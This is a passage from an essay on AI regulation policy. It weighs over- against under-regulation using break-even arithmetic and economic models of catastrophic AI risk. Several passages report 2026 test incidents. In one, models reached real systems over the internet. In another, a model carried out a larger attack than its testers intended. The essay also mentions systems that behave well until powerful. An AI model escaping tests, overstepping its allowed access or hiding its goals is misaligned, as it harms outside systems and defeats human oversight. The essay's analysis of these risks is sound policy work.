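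Another worry is that a mild rule can turn into a harsh one. A Hoover Institution paper describes an executive order of June 2026 under which AI companies could voluntarily share their models with federal evaluators. The order stated that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic later decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later, after private talks and with new restrictions. OpenAI delayed its own new model after a reported request from the White House.

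Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. So does *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, though it comes from the center-left Center for American Progress. Londoño considers this worse in some ways than the process for approving new drugs, because the government has no public standard for a safe model and companies have no proper way to appeal.

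The episode is good evidence that officials can stretch a voluntary scheme within weeks. It's weaker evidence of over-regulation, because the government published too little for outsiders to judge whether the models were dangerous. It also isn't evidence against legislation as such. Londoño wants Congress to create a process with clear limits that covers only significant risks, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* cites the same events to support mandatory testing.

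Some critics expect a country that restricts AI to fall behind its rivals. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) thinks many nations would never agree to stop developing AI while their adversaries continue, so a country that paused alone could lose its lead without removing the danger. In *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) argues that companies use the most capable models to find weaknesses in their own systems, and that a pause would give cyberattackers time to catch up.

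### A near-certain cost and an uncertain catastrophe

If governments have all these reasons to err, they will almost certainly make a harmful mistake eventually. Suppose a government writes 30 rules on AI over a decade, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of doing more harm than good. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Few people would put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same decade nearly that high. The Cato commentary describes a choice between speculative fears and tangible, growing benefits.

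But a government that considers 30 rules and rejects most of them will almost certainly make a mistake too, by rejecting at least one worth having. With enough decisions, both kinds of error are nearly inevitable, so the comparison has to include how much harm the errors do.

If the chance of a catastrophe that kills every American is 2% over the decade, and the $3 trillion rule from the worked example removes a tenth of that risk, the rule prevents the catastrophe in only 2 cases out of 1,000. In the other 998, the country pays $3 trillion and the rule prevents nothing. The expected benefit is still 0.02 × 0.1 × $3,400 trillion, or $6.8 trillion, which is more than twice the cost, but someone who judged the rule by how often it proved necessary would reject it.

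Even if over-regulation is by far the more likely error, its critics lose the argument unless it's also costly enough. Their case is stronger if they include benefits that a narrow estimate of costs leaves out. If the rule reduced national output by a tenth throughout the decade, it would cost about $30 trillion, and its break-even probability would rise from 0.9% to about 9%. The Cato commentary cites forecasts that AI will raise US output by between 1% and 15% over a decade. To cost $30 trillion within ten years, a single rule would therefore have to prevent most of the gain in an optimistic forecast, though it might also reduce growth later. An incident-reporting duty is very unlikely to have such a large effect, but a long ban might.

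Wildavsky also argued that someone who completes a proper risk assessment and then says "Let's be conservative" has counted the badness of each outcome twice, because the assessment already weighs outcomes by how bad they would be. This is a reasonable objection to adding a safety margin to a calculation that already allows for risk aversion, but it doesn't help critics who dislike the result of the calculation itself, in which extinction already has an enormous weight.

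### When nobody is left to learn

The Cato commentary also appeals to history. New technologies nearly always arouse fears, sometimes of doomsday, but the commentary argues that the benefits dwarfed the harms in every past case. Even if that is true, the record can't rule out a risk large enough to matter. If each of 100 major technologies had carried a 1% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a clean record would be unsurprising. A 1% risk over ten years is above the break-even probability of the $3 trillion rule.

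The record is also poor evidence that a technology cannot kill everyone, since nobody would be left to record it if one had. A society can learn from an exploding boiler or a reactor accident because most people survive.

Most inventions on the list could never have killed everyone. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* identifies nuclear weapons as the first technology that could destroy most or all of the world's population, and notes that the world has come extremely close to a nuclear catastrophe. It contrasts them with natural dangers, which have a much longer record. If nature had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping out humanity each century, people would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so the natural risk is probably lower. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. Even if they carried a 1% chance of global catastrophe every year, humanity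 would have had a 45% chance of avoiding one so far. An AI system that could do as much damage would start with no record.

Wildavsky argued that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. When one company fails, others learn from it, and when one reactor breaks down, engineers redesign the rest. Short pointed out that this requires the parts to fail independently. Extinction would violate that condition, and an AI system that escaped control and spread worldwide would threaten the whole system at once. Short also criticized Wildavsky for giving too little weight to thresholds beyond which recovery is impossible, citing damage to the biosphere as an example.

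Wildavsky allowed exceptions. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that he would still guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and that he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that people who believe the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. The two sides disagree about whether AI presents a danger of that kind.

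Events in 2026 show both how trial and error can make AI safer and where it might fail. Senator Bernie Sanders asked three AI companies for a pause after several models got out of control in tests. Londoño replies that Anthropic's and Meta's testers had mistakenly given their models internet access, and that Anthropic's model treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an OpenAI model carried out a more complex attack than its testers had intended. Londoño thinks the companies should use these cases to build better test environments, and that defenders learned about weaknesses they had overlooked from the OpenAI incident.

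That is the kind of learning Wildavsky had in mind, and it seems to have worked because people contained the models and could study what had happened. Londoño's explanation also gives some support to regulation. If a simple mistake in setting up a test can send a model into other people's computers, a legal standard for such tests looks more useful.

### Could a regulator choose the right rule?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error. Thierer replied in a 2023 study that this doesn't mean precaution should be the default. He notes that Bostrom thinks halting technological development would require something close to ending invention everywhere. Bostrom prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but admits that this is hard. Thierer also makes the standard objection that precautions carry their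 own risks, and he adds hostility between nations to those risks.

The critics' best reply is that regulators often can't know enough to prevent harm in advance. According to the Econlib article, Wildavsky thought they would need to know what harm to expect, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. AEI (2024), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, used Wildavsky's book to argue against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed that year. It objected that the bill seemed to assume a government committee could choose the proper safety measures. Even sympathetic researchers such as Romanosky and colleagues describe the effectiveness of legal measures against catastrophic harm from AI as uncertain. They asked 24 experts which measures looked most promising.

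This reply concerns r, the share of the risk that a rule removes in the break-even formula. If regulators are as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, the average r is zero, and no loss, however large, can justify the rule. But the result changes quickly if regulators know even a little. If they have a 55% chance of lowering the risk by a tenth and a 45% chance of raising it by a tenth, the average r is one-hundredth, and the $3 trillion rule has a break-even probability of about 9%. If they have a 75% chance of being right, the break-even probability falls to under 2%.

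The reply is therefore strong against a law that prescribes detailed safety techniques for systems nobody has built yet, but much weaker against duties to report incidents or allow outside tests, which don't require officials to know in advance what will go wrong. Those duties produce the knowledge that resilience depends on, so Wildavsky's argument gives some reason to favor them if complying with them costs little. A ban on more capable systems doesn't require officials to predict how a catastrophe would unfold either, but it would give up far more of the benefits, and it would protect people only if other countries stopped too.

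## The case for calculating: what economic models recommend

Some economists think governments can weigh the harm from over-regulating AI and the harm from under-regulating it in a single calculation, even with rough inputs. Shulman and Thornley give a political reason for doing so. One well-known argument for preventing existential catastrophe rests on the value of future generations, and it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government could not base its policy on that argument. In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, citizens pay only what their own safety is worth to them.

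The break-even test gives a yes-or-no answer about a single rule. Economic models can also address questions of degree, such as how long to run a dangerous technology, how much to spend on safety, how quickly to adopt AI, and how many people should try a system before general release.

### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with the usual 2%, but might kill everyone in any year it runs. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. It should run the AI for another year as long as

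δ × v < g,

where δ is the chance of extinction in that year, g is the growth the year would bring, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

If the annual risk of catastrophe, δ, is 1%, the expected loss of life from running the AI for another year is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That year also brings 10% growth, so the risk is worth taking. If δ is 2%, the loss is equivalent to 12% of consumption, which exceeds the gain from growth, so society should never switch the AI on.

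In the 1% case, society should stop once v reaches 10. This eventually happens because v rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose by dying and an extra dollar means less to them. How soon it happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra income loses its value. Jones measures this with γ, which is the same as η in Weitzman's dismal theorem. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling.

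Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If γ is 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

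The formula also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. Using a single national figure for the value of life hides this disagreement. With γ at 2, someone consuming half the US average has a v of 2.5 and should accept a risk of up to 4% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone consuming twice the average has a v of 13 and should accept no more than about 0.8%.

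### When AI also lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. When society adopts AI, everyone dies at once with probability δ, and otherwise the faster growth lasts forever. If U₀ is welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare if the gamble succeeds, adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) × U₁ is greater than U₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁.

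With γ at 2, welfare is 7/D − 1/(D + g), where g is the growth rate and D is the rate at which people discount future years. Jones sets D at 2%, half of which accounts for the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes. Ordinary growth of 2% gives welfare of 350 − 25 = 325. Growth of 10% gives 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

If AI brought infinite consumption immediately, welfare would be 350 and the acceptable risk would rise only to 7.1%, because 10% growth would already bring people close to the ceiling. If AI instead produced 10% growth and halved the ordinary death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, D would fall to 1.5%. Welfare would then be about 458, and the acceptable risk would rise to 29%.

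| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

A cure for cancer and a lower risk of extinction both reduce a person's chance of dying, so the cure, unlike extra income, doesn't lose value as people get richer. The case against over-regulation is therefore stronger when it emphasizes medicine than when it emphasizes economic growth. Jones assumes that the cures and the dangerous system arrive together. But if narrower medical AI could provide many of the cures, a rule that restricted only the most capable general-purpose models would keep much of the benefit.

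The percentages in the table are break-even probabilities for a permanent ban that works perfectly. The survey median of 5% from the worked example is almost the same as the 4.9% cutoff, so someone who accepted both numbers would have little reason to favor or oppose the ban. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the cutoffs. The weight given to future people can raise or lower the cutoffs.

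The second model allows only two choices, adopting AI now or never adopting it. Jones recognizes that society might do better to wait while safety research reduces the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*, a post that extends his work to pauses, was corrected in August 2025 because its original code had found the best pause among similar options but not the best overall. With the corrected code, some pause was the best choice in certain cases.

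### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and considers how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4% of a year's output by limiting their activity in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year.

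His central equation is

s/(1 − s) = e × δ × V,

where s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the remaining risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, e, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks 0.01 is a cautious figure for e. With a 1% risk and a V of 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on safety.

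In a fuller calculation, he assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. The recommended budget is then 15.8% of output a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces the budget to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the budget is 5.9%.

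Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He also varied the effectiveness of spending and the number of years before the danger arrived. The average recommended budget was 8.1% of output. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of output in 65.1%. When he raised the maximum initial risk to 10%, the average budget rose to 20.7%, and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 12.8%. The recommended budget was zero mainly when the risk was low and the measures were ineffective.

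However, these budgets look much too large on Jones's own figures. Output is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. He values removing the entire 1% risk at only $100,000, and the spending would remove just a third of it. The March 2025 draft seems to mix up its units, comparing the cost of one year's spending with a reduction in risk that takes ten years of spending to achieve.

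Counting the cost over all ten years changes the conclusion. Spending 1% of output a year would cost each person about $8,500 over the decade and reduce the risk by about 0.033 percentage points, which is worth about $3,300. No spending would be justified unless the initial risk were above about 2.5% or the spending reduced risk by more than Jones assumes. With the same correction, the quick calculation would give about 0.18% of output instead of 1.8%. That is still over $50 billion a year for the United States, which would pay for a great deal of safety research and inspection. The Covid-19 comparison has a similar weakness, as Jones partly acknowledges, because the pandemic was relatively short.

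The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the faulty comparison. Removing a 1% risk of everyone's death is worth a large sum, even if nobody cares about future generations. How much of that sum a government should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and Jones has no measurements of that.

### Slower adoption when the damage may be permanent

Harms short of extinction might also be hard to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that it might be unable to give up even if it proves harmful. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

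In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. They also assume that the damage grows with the technology's productivity, since an AI that writes better, for example, can produce more convincing disinformation.

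Leaving out differences in how well the technology suits each sector, a sector should switch when

N − O > μ × λ × k × [O/(ρ − a) + (d − 1) × N/(ρ − b)].

Here N and O are yearly output with the new and old technologies, b and a are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The probability that a disaster is coming at all is μ, the yearly rate at which it would arrive is λ, and the chance that a sector cannot switch back is k. The yearly damage is d times the new technology's output. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped, which includes, for every future year, the old output the sector gives up and the damage in excess of its new output.

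Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of disaster and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without one lowers the probability, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors with little potential for harm should therefore adopt AI first, and the most dangerous ones last.

In their numerical example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back if a disaster happens, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60.

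A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of about $71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is $500, so being trapped is about seven times as bad. Faster growth also moves more of the technology's benefit into the distant future, so society loses a smaller share of it by waiting a few years.

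The gap between $71 and $500 is so large partly because 3.8% is close to the 4% discount rate. If the technology grew faster than 4%, these present values would be infinite, so the model works with Jones's 10% growth only if the discount rate is much higher. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the benefit, so faster growth there is a reason to adopt sooner. Someone who expects AI's harms to be modest could therefore accept the model and still favor rapid adoption.

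Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Wildavsky would probably have objected. If people discover faults mainly through use, waiting teaches them less. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, though it might also increase the risk, and they leave the question to future work.

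Acemoglu and Lensman are more confident that companies will adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that harms a democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know the harms in detail. A simpler policy is to bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe, and to let companies in other sectors choose whether to adopt it. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation, provided companies in every sector ignore part of the harm.

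They compare it to the EU's AI Act, which has stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. This seems a better guide to harms such as disinformation or cyberattacks than to extinction, because in their model the economy keeps running after a disaster.

### Approval in two stages

In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), people learn how dangerous AI is by using it. A developer can release an AI system to everyone immediately, or test it on a limited group and then either release it widely or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm to others, and neither can persuade the other before the test. This disagreement is central to both the March 2025 paper and a revision with the same title (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), which also covers developers who suffer none of the harm.

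In the policy they recommend, the regulator first compares the expected benefit with the expected harm. If the benefit is greater, the developer can release the system to everyone. If not, the regulator requires a test with a maximum number of users. The best number, m, is

m = κ × (α × Λ × M/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ, the number of users that guarantees an informative result. M is the whole population of potential users. A test on m people has a probability of (m/κ)^α of being informative, where α is between 0 and 1. Λ is the expected future benefit of the information, per potential user, divided by the net harm of letting one more person use the system now.

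For example, suppose a system has 100 million potential users and a test on 1 million of them would certainly be informative. If α is one-half and Λ is 0.01, the best test has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of being informative. If the regulator becomes more worried and Λ falls by half, the best test shrinks to 62,500 users, with a 25% chance of being informative. A more dangerous system should therefore have a smaller test, even though its dangers are more important to understand. After seeing the results, the regulator reconsiders the benefits and harms and either approves the system or orders its withdrawal.

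Unlike a tax, a cap on the number of users doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes. Having to pay a tax for all the harm would give a developer reason to be careful, but an optimistic developer would expect to pay very little, and one who thought the harm was zero would release anything. The government could instead charge for the expected harm in advance, but the correct tax depends on what the developer privately believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

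Taxing companies after harm occurs also works badly if the damage exceeds what they can pay. But *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, in which Gans models two competing technologies, finds that holding companies liable for harm works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios, although the best policy depends on how large the harm is compared with the benefits. Guerreiro and colleagues agree that payments for actual harm can work well when developers know much more than regulators, developers and regulators mostly agree about the danger, and courts can enforce the payments.

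The two-stage policy is optimal in the model only because Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is correct, the same policy delays good products and withdraws some. Critics of over-regulation could reasonably say that relying on the regulator's beliefs assumes away their main complaint. A defender might reply that somebody has to decide, and that a test at least gives both sides new evidence.

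For catastrophic risks, the model's more important assumption is that harm is proportional to the number of users, which makes a small test fairly safe. That assumption fits an app that manipulates its users or spreads false information, but not a system that could escape during a test or help a single user make a pathogen. If a release cannot be reversed at all, the model has no testing stage, and the regulator allows only systems with an expected net benefit.

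The policy has real-world counterparts. In 2015, the UK's financial regulator started letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also mention Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before a wider release. Anthropic chose to do this itself, so developers sometimes test without a legal requirement. In the economic model, though, a developer without regulation exposes too many people during the test and releases some systems that the regulator would withdraw.

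### Working backward from the cost

All these models need a numerical estimate of how dangerous AI is. In an October 2025 report, RAND researchers instead consider what would justify the costs of prevention, mitigation and response.

The $3 trillion rule from the worked example has to remove at least 1.8% of the risk to be worthwhile if the risk is 5%, and about 9% of it if the risk is 1%. If the risk is below 0.09%, the rule is not worth its cost even if it removes all the danger. An official who doubts every estimate of the risk can still use such figures to reject a rule whose supporters would have to claim an implausible effect.

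Prevention reduces the probability of a disaster, while mitigation and response mainly reduce the damage. The benefit of either can be calculated in the same way if we know what share of the expected loss it would avoid. Better hospitals might halve the deaths from a pandemic started with AI's help, but no response is possible after extinction. Spending on response is therefore easier to justify for smaller disasters.

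Such spending may have benefits beyond safety. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) examines how much of AI's benefit would remain in scenarios with different levels of harm from AI accidents. He argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive lead over other countries. If he is right, counting all resilience spending as a cost of safety would overstate the cost of safety.

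### Common ground and made-up numbers

None of these economists' models supports either ignoring the danger or imposing a ban whatever the risk. The economists also give similar reasons for some government involvement. Acemoglu and Lensman, and Guerreiro and colleagues, expect companies to move too fast because other people bear much of the harm, and Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient for the same reason. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the economists build in the assumption that companies ignore some of the harm. The assumption is still plausible, especially for a catastrophe that would bankrupt any company responsible.

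The models disagree about whether faster growth from AI is a reason to accept more risk. In Jones's model, faster growth makes a given risk more acceptable, while in Acemoglu and Lensman's it can be a reason to wait. They differ because Jones assumes the danger is that everyone dies, which is the same loss however much AI raises growth, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume the damage rises with productivity. A government would have to decide which assumption fits the danger it's worried about before it could use either result.

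A common objection is that such calculations only reflect the opinions used as inputs. A news report in DT Next describes the extinction probabilities Jones gathered as "estimates, or guesstimates." Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his 2023 paper "completely made up." Yet when γ is 1, the choice between them determines whether society should run AI for 40 years or not at all. A politician could easily find inputs to support a policy they already wanted, and the formula would make the choice look more scientific than it was.

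Jones answers that he never meant to give an exact recommendation. He built simple models to show which forces matter, knowing that nobody can measure some of the inputs precisely. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution and say the key numbers are hugely uncertain.

This is a good defense of some of the results. Few people would have guessed that, with γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. A government should therefore look harder at what AI could do for medicine than at forecasts of economic growth. But the defense doesn't justify a specific budget such as 8.1% of output, which depends on the ranges Jones chose and on the apparent mistake about units.

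Jones also thinks people can act without knowing the exact risk. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that even a 1% probability would justify actions that are "economically large and meaningful." At $10 million a life, a 1% risk of losing every American is an expected loss of $34 trillion, so he is right if the actions work well enough. At one in a million, the expected loss is $3.4 billion, which would justify a research program but not a rule that slowed the whole industry. His argument therefore depends on having some reason to believe that the risk is closer to 1% than to one in a million.

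## The case that catastrophe probabilities cannot guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* (now *AI as Normal Technology*), think nobody can show that the risk of extinction from AI is closer to 1% than to one in a million. They argued this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using extinction forecasts to justify costly rules, but not to academics making the forecasts or companies using them privately.

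Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a gambler offering odds on a horse race, a government that bans companies from publishing their AI models owes people an explanation, especially those who would have benefited from the models. If the ban rests on a probability, someone has to be able to explain that probability to a skeptic. They know of only three ways to do that: by citing past frequencies, a model of how the event happens, or the forecaster's own judgment.

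### Frequencies, models and judgment

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, which is good enough for setting prices. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

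The blogger Scott Alexander, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% in 2023, shows in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* how such estimates can depend on the choice of historical comparison. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since it took up farming, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

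A good model can help estimate the probability of an event even without a record of how often it happens. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Researchers have no comparable model for AI. Some estimate when AI will match human abilities by assuming it needs about as much computing power as the brain, but that assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

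The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment, and the judgments of informed people differ by a factor of 100 or more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which forecasters to trust about rare disasters, as they could in other fields. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower and so exaggerates rare dangers. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster had the better score.

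The objection overstates the difficulty of checking forecasts of rare events, because a test can concentrate on such events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none of them happens, the forecasts were probably too high, since if they were accurate, the chance of seeing no disasters would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a forecaster who passed such a test on earthquakes and bank failures might still be wrong about AI, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

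Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials understand the numbers. Lina Khan, who then led the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. In an expected-value calculation, a 15% chance of billions of deaths would be an emergency, and even a 1% chance could justify halting AI development. Relying on a made-up number could therefore do a lot of damage.

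### Policies for any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible, rather than restrictions. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) lists many of these "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Their general aim is resilience, meaning limiting the damage from shocks wherever they come from. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, which would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

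The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Limits on who can obtain nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are public. The paper argues that restrictions would keep a dangerous capability from spreading widely for a few months at most, and that governments should use any such delay to strengthen defenses. It acknowledges that governments have been bad at this so far.

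Resilience seems a better answer to misuse than to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle whether it is. They expect organizations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that dangerous faults show up early. Such trials might not expose a system that behaves well until it has enough power. They acknowledge this possibility but consider deception an engineering problem that developers can manage.

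They also recommend some policies that are not "no regret", such as releasing models openly. Open release spreads power and helps defenders if AI develops like earlier technologies, but they accept that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. However, nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so this advice depends on judging that uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely.

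### Doubt cuts both ways

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would probably increase the risk, as the essay claims. The reader wanted policies that also help if the risk is high.

Under the break-even test, the $3 trillion rule from the worked example is worth its cost if the risk over ten years is above 0.9%. A legislator who accepts the other figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not she names a number.

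Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to limit freedom. That may be a good principle, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. People who might die in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk, and they could reasonably reject a policy that lets companies impose it. The principle is a stronger argument against banning open models, which takes something valuable from identifiable people, than against requiring incident reports.

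Alexander describes a cruder mistake, which he calls the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, of concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that society should go ahead with it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite make this mistake, since they want governments to prepare.

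Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) argues for putting numerical probabilities on one-off events. If an expert says that a Mars landing before 2050 is "unlikely", she might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each. A percentage removes the ambiguity without implying any extra knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can put probabilities on one-off events, but they don't think the estimates for AI extinction are good enough for policy.

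People can also use numbers to check whether they are responding sensibly to events. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried colleague puts it at 10%. Both think there is a 50% chance of a serious loss-of-control incident within five years if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 1% chance if it isn't. If the incident happens, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability) raises the skeptic's estimate to about 5% and the colleague's to about 85%. If it doesn't, both estimates fall by roughly half. They would still disagree, but neither could dismiss the incident as irrelevant without contradicting their earlier estimates.

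Alexander goes further and says that someone who knew nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This rule is hard to accept as a guide to policy, because the probability depends on how we divide up the possibilities. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, each gets 50%. If we split survival into a good future and a bad one, extinction gets a third. Alexander thinks people know enough about AI to make a better estimate than 50%.

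Another comment on the 2024 essay raises a problem with using these estimates. In the break-even test, p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule. It's easy to imagine what would happen if nobody did anything about asteroids, but it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for AI. Companies already try to make their AI systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who says 5% may also be assuming that governments will regulate. In that case, the risk without regulation is higher than 5%, and an official who uses the figure to decide against regulating has underestimated the risk.

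### How much evidence to wait for

Narayanan also co-wrote, with 16 others, a statement on how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) says that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. It calls for more research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines, and proposes a blueprint that would match possible findings to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will ever help someone make a biological weapon might still agree on what to do if tests show that it can.

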